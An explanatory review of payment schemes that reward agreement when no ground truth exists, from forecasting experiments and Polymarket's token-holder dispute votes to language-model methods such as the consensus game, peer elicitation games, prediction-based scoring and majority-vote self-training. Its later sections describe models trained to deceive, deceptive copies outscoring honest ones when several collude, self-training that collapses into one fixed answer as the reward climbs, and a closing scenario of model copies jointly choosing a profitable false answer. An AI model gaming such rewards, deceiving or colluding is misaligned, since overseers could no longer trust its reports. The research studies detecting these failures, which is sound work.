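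Karger and colleagues gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people recruited online. They paid one group a fixed amount, another for accuracy, and a third for how well they predicted the forecasts of "superforecasters", a separately recruited group of highly skilled forecasters. The third group was significantly more accurate than the group on fixed pay, and slightly but not significantly less accurate than the group paid for accuracy. They also spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as the group paid for accuracy.

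These are among the most promising results for any payment scheme without ground truth, but the experiment made the problem easier because the superforecasters were paid for accuracy and weren't trying to match the participants. The two groups therefore couldn't settle on a convenient false answer together. A participant who expected the superforecasters' forecasts to be close to the truth did best by estimating the truth as well as she could.

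Two groups of equals would face a harder problem, because a forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't has a reason to leave it out of her forecast, just as the dog breeder does when paired with a novice. Lehmann raises this concern too and adds that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding.

Karger and colleagues also asked two teams of experienced forecasters to predict each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams produced fairly similar estimates. This shows the method is practical, but not that it is accurate, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that was never tried.

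Two other studies in Lehmann's review are less encouraging. In the first, people earned more if their forecasts of Australian box-office revenues were close to the median forecast. They did better than chance but much worse than when they were paid for accuracy on other questions, though the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty. In the second, a version of peer prediction produced no significant gain in accuracy over the alternatives, and the average error in every group was larger than random guessing would have produced.

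### Voters who lose money if they disagree

Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, uses an agreement payment to settle disputes over who has won. The bets run on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and the programs that pay them out need an outside source of facts, known as an oracle. Polymarket's international site uses an oracle called UMA. According to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* and Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, it works as follows:

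1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit, often about $750.
2. Others have two hours to dispute the proposal by putting up a deposit of their own.
3. If two proposals in a row meet with a dispute, holders of the UMA cryptocurrency vote. They have one vote per token and submit their votes in secret before revealing them.
4. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to voters on the winning side.

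As in any scheme that pays people for agreeing, a voter who expects most of the others to choose a false answer gains by choosing it too. Secret voting limits copying, but voters discuss each case on the chat platform Discord and can announce their votes there.

A voter may also have bet on the outcome. Suppose her bet pays B if the answer is "No", and being on the winning side of the vote is worth s more to her than being on the losing side. Let y be the probability that "Yes" wins however she votes, n the probability that "No" does, and d the probability that her vote decides the result. She is on the winning side with probability y + d if she votes "Yes" and n + d if she votes "No". Voting "No" also raises her chance of winning the bet by d, so it pays her more if

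d × B > (y − n) × s.

The true answer matters here only if it influences the other voters. A voter with no bet, or with too few tokens to affect the result, follows the likely majority. But suppose a large holder has bet on "No". She thinks that "Yes" will win regardless of her vote with probability 0.85, that "No" will win regardless with probability 0.05, and that her vote will decide the result with probability 0.10. She gains by voting "No" if her bet is worth more than eight times s.

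Voting power is concentrated enough for this to matter. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that nine holders controlled half the voting power. All UMA tokens were worth about $46 million in May, far less than the $345 million in the Iran peace market.

Devor reports that the financial magazine *Barron's* analyzed 50 randomly chosen disputes. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the outcome, and they always voted in line with their bets. Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that the *Wall Street Journal* also found voters ruling on their own bets. These findings show a conflict of interest but don't prove that anyone voted dishonestly, because someone who sincerely believes the answer is "No" would bet on it and vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur,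 told *Barron's* that these votes had not changed any of the results.

### Did Strategy sell its bitcoin in time?

In a June 2026 dispute, voters agreed almost unanimously on an answer that many bettors considered false. Bettors had wagered on whether Strategy, a company known for its large holdings of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. The Defiant (2026) put the market's trading volume at more than $60 million. On June 1, Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31.

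People who had bet on "Yes" argued that the sale happened before the deadline. People who had bet on "No" replied that nobody had confirmed it until afterwards. On June 1, Polymarket added a note to the market's page saying that confirmation after the deadline did not count. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), 98.6% of the voting power then went to "No". One trader claimed to have lost $500,000 after betting on "Yes" on June 1, while the market was still open.

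We can learn little from the vote about whether the sale happened, which neither side disputed. Voters may have agreed with Polymarket's interpretation or felt bound by it. But even a voter who disagreed had a reason to vote "No", because everyone could tell from the note which answer the others would probably choose. The research arm of the investment firm Galaxy criticised Polymarket for clarifying the rule after people had placed their bets, and proposed making the criteria final when a market opens.

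An earlier market is a clearer example of voters following a signal. About $12 million depended on whether Donald Trump had talked to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump said that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. When a voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced on Discord that he would choose "Yes", the market's probability of "Yes" rose as high as 96.5%, although there was no fresh news. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus among credible reports that the conversation had taken place. Dozens of voters switched, and "No" won. They may have sincerely found Polymarket's statement convincing, but the payment rule also encouraged them to switch.

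Polymarket defends the system by saying that voters who choose incorrectly lose tokens, which discourages them from voting against a verifiable outcome. The penalty has this effect only if most of the voting power supports the correct answer, because a vote counts as incorrect when it is on the losing side. The company also says that only 0.21% of its markets went to a vote over 12 months, but there were 354 votes in March 2026 alone, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Polymarket once refunded traders because it thought the voters were wrong. But it refused refunds in a $7 million market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States after a large token holder swung the vote, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution*.

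Rule changes have so far not altered how voters are paid. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) describes a change in August 2025 that lets only approved users propose outcomes. This should reduce careless proposals, but it doesn't affect who votes. Polymarket's newer US site doesn't use UMA, and The Paypers reports that a planned Polymarket token may replace UMA voting elsewhere. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that the existing process is open to manipulation. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reports that another market went into final review in December 2026 after two disputed proposals.

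### How well do people work out what pays?

Polymarket's voters have money at stake and can practise on hundreds of disputes. Most people who fill in a survey or label images have neither advantage, and the experiments suggest that they often miss the most profitable answer. In the Halloween game, players quickly found a profitable false answer when the payments fitted in a four-entry table. With four players and eight possible payments, over half answered almost at random under one rule. Those players would have earned about $0.07 more per round by being honest if their peers had been honest too.

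Some people also pass up money they could have earned by lying. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, one group earned a bonus for claiming to recognise items, with no truth serum applied. They could have claimed all 72 items but claimed only 43 on average, giving up $2.89 of a possible $7.20. Along with the honesty of people on flat pay in the Halloween game, this suggests that a scorer shouldn't assume everyone will lie unless a payment rule prevents it.

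A more complicated rule can make reports worse. *Eliciting health beliefs* (2026) notes that the truth serum's prediction questions require more mental effort and make the method less transparent. Explaining the payments doesn't necessarily help. *Belief Elicitation* tested a rule that pays in chances of winning a prize, much as Miller and colleagues proposed, and checks reports against the truth. Participants already knew the probability they were asked to report, and reporting it was their best choice. But when the researchers explained the payments in full, more than 40% of the reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth.

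## What happens when the agents are language models?

A language model can disagree with itself. It may say that Barack Obama was born in Nairobi, then reject "Nairobi" when someone asks whether that answer is correct. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, turn such conflicts into a game with an agreement payment. The same model plays both roles, as a generator that gives answers and a discriminator that judges them:

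1. A coin toss decides whether the generator should give a correct or an incorrect answer.
2. The generator picks an answer from a fixed list.
3. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received.
4. Both earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

Because nobody checks the answer against the truth, the players earn the full payment whether "Honolulu" means correct and "Nairobi" means incorrect, or the reverse. Both pairs of strategies are equilibria, as with raters who swap "high" and "low".

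To favour the true pair, Jacob and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as either player moves away from the model's original probabilities. Suppose the generator, when told to answer correctly, starts with a probability of 0.8 for Honolulu and 0.2 for Nairobi. With the weight of 0.1 used in their experiments, the penalty would be 0.1 × ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.02 for always saying "Honolulu" and 0.1 × ln(1/0.2) ≈ 0.16 for always saying "Nairobi". All the information about the truth comes from the starting probabilities, so if they were reversed, the penalty would favour the false answer by the same amount.

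The method improved accuracy on most of the tests. On the harder set of ARC, a collection of school science questions, LLaMA-13B (a small model from 2023) went from 51.9% to 61.4%. Most of that gain came before the game began, when Jacob and colleagues set the generator's starting probabilities. They did this by comparing how likely the model is to give an answer when it is meant to be correct and when it is meant to be incorrect, and that comparison alone reached 59.3%. On a test of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the same model scored 69.2% as a discriminator without the game and 61.1% after it, though different settings raised the second score to 70.6%.

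### When calling a wrong answer right pays more

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, object that the consensus game can reward a discriminator for misreporting. The reward depends on the instruction the generator received, which may have little to do with whether the answer is true. Suppose the generator says "Nairobi" 60% of the time when told to answer correctly and 30% of the time when told to answer incorrectly. A discriminator that sees "Nairobi" receives an average reward of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 0.67 for calling it correct and 0.33 for calling it incorrect, even if it judges the answer to be wrong.

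This argument leaves out the penalty, which keeps a confident discriminator from changing its answer. With Jacob and colleagues' settings, a discriminator facing this generator still leans towards "incorrect" if it was at least 82% sure of that answer at the start, while a less confident one switches to "correct".

Chen and colleagues replace the single discriminator with several, and pay each by comparing its reports with those of the others. Their Peer Elicitation Games work as follows:

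1. The generator answers a batch of questions, and each discriminator reports whether it considers each answer correct.
2. The scorer pays every discriminator by the determinant rule, which rewards reports that are related to a peer's across several questions. A discriminator's total is the sum of its payments from all its peers.
3. Each discriminator raises the probability of reports that would increase its payment and lowers the probability of the others. In the experiments, this happened ten times for each batch of eight questions.
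4. The majority verdict of the discriminators serves as a stand-in for the truth. The generator earns a reward when this verdict matches the instruction it received.

The procedure changes only the probabilities of the reports and leaves the models themselves as they were. Chen and colleagues used three discriminators with about 7 billion parameters each (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a common measure of its size). They compared the final majority with majority votes that used other ways of ranking the answers. The table adds the accuracy of the best single discriminator before the game:

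| | Best other majority vote | Best discriminator alone | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

The gain on ARC-Challenge is 9 percentage points over the other votes but only 4 over the best discriminator. The other votes did badly partly because two of the three discriminators were weak, with accuracies of 57% and 60%. On GPQA, every method did worse than random guessing, which is right 25% of the time because each question has four options.

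The comparison also doesn't show how much the determinant rule contributed. Measuring that would require running the same three discriminators once with determinant payments and once with simple agreement payments.

### Do separate models make separate mistakes?

The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy in this game assumes conditional independence. Chen and colleagues argue that the assumption holds naturally because the discriminators process the questions separately. This prevents them from copying one another's first answers, but models that learned the same misconception can still repeat it. One discriminator was also the same model as the generator, and another came from the same Qwen family.

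Their own results suggest that the errors were related. After the game, the three discriminators were right on 85.0%, 86.2% and 86.0% of the ARC-Challenge questions. If they had erred independently, at least two of them would have been right on 94.5% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 87.0%, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Before the game, the corresponding figures were 74.5% and 70.7%, a gap of 3.8 points.

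The updates help explain why the gap grew. They change a discriminator's report on each question using payments that depend on its peers' reports on that question, so the discriminator moves towards its peers' verdicts. This can help a weak model with a strong peer, but the final votes are no longer separate judgements.

Other studies measure shared errors directly. If a question had three equally tempting wrong options, two models that both missed it independently would pick the same one a third of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%.

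*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models and finds that some pairs almost always make the same mistake when both are wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so on 99.9%. More accurate models were more likely to share errors, so as models improve, they agree more often, but their remaining mistakes do not become more independent.

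Confidence doesn't reliably expose these mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 GPQA questions. All four missed six of the questions, and when models from both companies gave the same wrong answer, they mostly gave it with high confidence. The sample is small, and not all of the paper's tests for shared errors were statistically significant. The paper also notes that flawed questions may explain some of the overlap, because if the answer key is wrong, models that agree on the right answer appear to share an error.

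### Learning only near honesty

The theorems about learning in Peer Elicitation Games also assume that each discriminator's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it gives each report, stays close to a reference policy such as honest reporting as it learns. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with a model that developers have already fine-tuned to behave this way.

Much of the truthful reporting that the payments are supposed to produce comes from this restriction. The paper says that learning converges to a unique equilibrium, which is truthful. But the determinant rule pays the same if everyone swaps "correct" and "incorrect", so the equilibrium can be unique only if the restriction rules out the swap.

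One of the theorems also assumes that the expected payment curves downwards around the honest policy. But the determinant rule's expected payment curves upwards, because it is proportional to (x − z)², where x and z are the probabilities that a discriminator reports "correct" after judging an answer correct and incorrect, respectively. Learning can still lead to honesty, because the payment grows as x − z rises from any positive value towards 1. If x − z starts below zero, the same learning process makes the reports more consistent with the discriminators' judgements, but with the labels swapped.

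### Scoring an answer by what it helps predict

Peer Elicitation Games need many questions with the same two possible verdicts. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score free-form answers to a single question instead. They give one model's answer to a weak model and measure how much it helps the weak model predict a third model's answer:

score = ln Pr(other answer | this answer) − ln Pr(other answer).

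The weak model supplies both probabilities. Qiu and colleagues call it the expert, but "predictor" describes its job better. It uses each answer in turn to help predict the others.

This is close to the forecast rule of Miller and colleagues, with a language model in place of the scorer's table of probabilities. In the rating example, a rater with a bad experience would expect +0.028 for reporting "low" and −0.041 for reporting "high". The difference of 0.069 is the same as under the forecast rule because the subtracted term doesn't depend on her report.

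Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score. The proof assumes that all the models share a prior and that the predictor gives the probabilities that follow from how the others actually behave. If everyone always said "high", such a predictor would give "high" a probability of 1, and every score would be zero. With a fixed predictor whose probabilities were still based on honest reporting, each rater would score ln(0.712 / 0.65) ≈ 0.090, compared with an average of 0.015 for honesty. The method includes a score for training the predictors, but the experiments did not use it.

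A second theorem covers models with different priors, provided that there are enough participants and predictors. For a question with four options, even moderate differences between priors can require about 720 participants and 720 predictors to limit the possible gain from lying to less than 0.1 with 95% certainty. The training experiment used four participants and one predictor.

In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair the damage without using any correct answers:

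1. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from 85 subject areas. One copy had instructions to deceive.
2. A predictor with only 135 million parameters scored the answers.
3. Further training taught the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs.

The model regained most of its lost accuracy, and more than when it was trained on direct judgements from either the same small model or a judge with 7 billion parameters. However, three of the four copies had no instructions to deceive, so the scores came from a mostly honest group.

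### Weak predictors and strong deceivers

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether scores based on prediction could separate honest answers from deceptive ones. A model asked to judge the answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times its size. The prediction-based scores could still separate the answers when the deceivers were more than 100 times larger than the predictor, and they usually did so better as the size difference grew.

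Qiu and colleagues explain this with a courtroom analogy. A less capable juror depends more on a witness than one who can work out much of the case alone, so honest testimony helps that juror more and false testimony does more harm. But the pattern is uneven. When the participants had 7 billion parameters, a predictor with half a billion gave the honest participant the higher score on 80% of questions, while one with 3 billion did so on only 44%.

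Telling honest models from deceptive ones is easier than telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct was 0.10 with the smallest predictor, 0.19 with one of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but this can explain only part of the shortfall, because an evenly spread score that perfectly separated correct from incorrect answers at its midpoint would still have a correlation of 0.87.

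The scores are more useful as averages. Qiu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between average scores and average accuracy across subject areas. The correlation was about 0.80 for mathematics, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. A developer could use the scores to compare two models at mathematics, but not to judge reliably whether a particular answer is true.

How well the method works also depends on how many of the agents are deceptive. In one trial with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive copy scored below the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored above the honest ones. This is expected when scores are based on prediction, because one deceptive answer can help predict another.

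A smaller predictor, with 360 million parameters, did better. It still favoured honesty when two of the four participants were deceptive, and gave mixed results when three were. Even then, a participant that switched to deception by itself usually lowered its own score. Small predictors also worked better than large ones when Qiu and colleagues tested equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different families. They prove their theorems for a participant that deceives alone, and leave protection against collusion to future work.

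### Training a model on its own majority answer

The simplest use of agreement in training needs only one model. The model answers the same question many times, the developer treats the most common answer as correct, and training rewards every response that gives that answer. *TTRL* (2025) applies this method, called test-time reinforcement learning, to the test questions themselves. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it more than tripled the accuracy of single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B without an answer key.

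Rewarding the majority answer makes a model more consistent, which can raise or lower its accuracy. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 45% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and these figures are reversed on a second question. Its average accuracy is 42.5%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, it will always be right on the first question and always wrong on the second, for an average of 50%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on the majority reward drives the probability of the initially most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

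When a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples doesn't fix the error. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. The majority answer in a small sample may differ by chance from the model's most common answer, and a training method can allow for this. The most common answer may also be wrong, and the developer generally can't detect that bias without outside information. The paper's method addresses only the chance variation, and it equalled or beat the strongest existing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

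### Why wrong majorities can still help

Greater consistency can't explain all the gains, because the trained model in *TTRL* eventually did better than the original model's majority vote. It must have improved on some questions where the majority had been wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to the way training combines questions. Each step adds up the changes computed from hundreds of questions and applies the total to the whole model. A question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in its answer. Wrong labels therefore do little harm if their effects cancel out.

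Wilson and colleagues tested this by changing some of the rewards in a set with known answers. They compared each training step with the step that correct rewards would produce, using a measure that is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The measure stayed at 1 when they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, but fell to 0.29 when they reversed the same share according to response length. The real majority errors behaved like the random ones in all five models they studied.

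Errors harm training when they follow a pattern across questions, whereas peer payments fail when agents make the same error on one question. A model may be wrong about many individual facts without much damage. A widespread misconception or a preference for long answers could do more harm, because it pushes many answers in the same direction.

Training on correct labels still led to better results. Before training, a majority vote of 64 answers from the model was right on 74.7% of a set of mathematics problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 77.2% when training had used majority answers as labels and on 84.5% when it had used true answers. Wilson and colleagues also found that the small errors of successive steps accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would.

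### From agreement to collapse

Longer training can destroy the gains. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a model for matching the most common of its own 32 answers to each question. On two sets of mathematics problems, the model did about as well as one that learned from correct answers. On a third, harder set, its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. After the collapse, the model produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

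This is the uninformative equilibrium in which everyone says "high", except that the agents are repeated samples from one model. The reward is highest when all the samples match, and a model can achieve that most easily by ignoring the question. Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse:

- They held back 1% of the questions, with correct answers, to find the point where training should stop.
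- They took the majority answers from the original model, so that the changing model could not influence its own labels.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the questions, which they could identify by how often the model's answers agreed.

The first remedy requires a very small amount of ground truth. The second rules out learning from improved labels, but it reached similar accuracy and was more stable.

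In later studies, success depended on the model and the data. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports lasting gains from majority rewards only in models that had extra training in mathematics. A general model with 3 billion parameters improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps. A Llama model that had failed under majority rewards improved when the researchers first trained it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning.

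*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also describes early success followed by collapse, and finds that small datasets prevent the collapse. In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, a model trained on only 30 test questions soon gave consistent answers to nearly all of them and had little left to learn from the reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses original and rephrased versions of each question. With this method, voting accuracy stayed stable in tests where ordinary majority rewards led to a sharp decline.

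### Strategy and selection

Training makes high-scoring reports more likely, so a model can learn to give a false report that scores well without predicting what its peers will say, much as raters can by repeating whatever has been rewarded. The model that collapsed could therefore have done so without planning to exploit the reward.

Suppose a model in the rating example has honest peers, has seen evidence of a bad experience, and reports "low" with probability 0.9. Each training update multiplies the probability of each report by e raised to that report's expected payment, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Under the agreement payment, "low" earns 0.464 on average and "high" earns 0.536, so each update multiplies the odds of "low" by about 0.93. After 31 updates, the model is more likely to report "high" than "low". Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, each update raises the odds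 of "low" by about 26%.

The score gives no incentive to a model that has neither trained on it nor tried to maximise it. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, points out that theories of paid crowds assume that people put effort into gathering information, form beliefs and may misreport them for money. These assumptions may not hold for a pre-trained language model. Qiu and colleagues expect their theory to apply if models train on the scores or reason about how to raise them. Their tests used unmodified models, so they show how well the scores detect deception, but not whether the scores discourage it.

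Goel uses the idea behind the truth serum only to select answers. The method divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after just a question mark. For example, Amsterdam may be a likely answer to many questions about Dutch cities, so the correction favours The Hague when the question asks for the seat of government. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, this raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, although it didn't help in every category.

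The difference between strategy and selection also affects which safeguards work. Training can reinforce only the reports that a model tries, and a false report may take hundreds of steps to become common. A developer who checks a few answers during training can stop it before that happens, as Shafayat and colleagues did. But a model that understood the payment rule could give the profitable false answer to the first question. Several copies of it might choose the same false answer without communicating, because they would reason alike.
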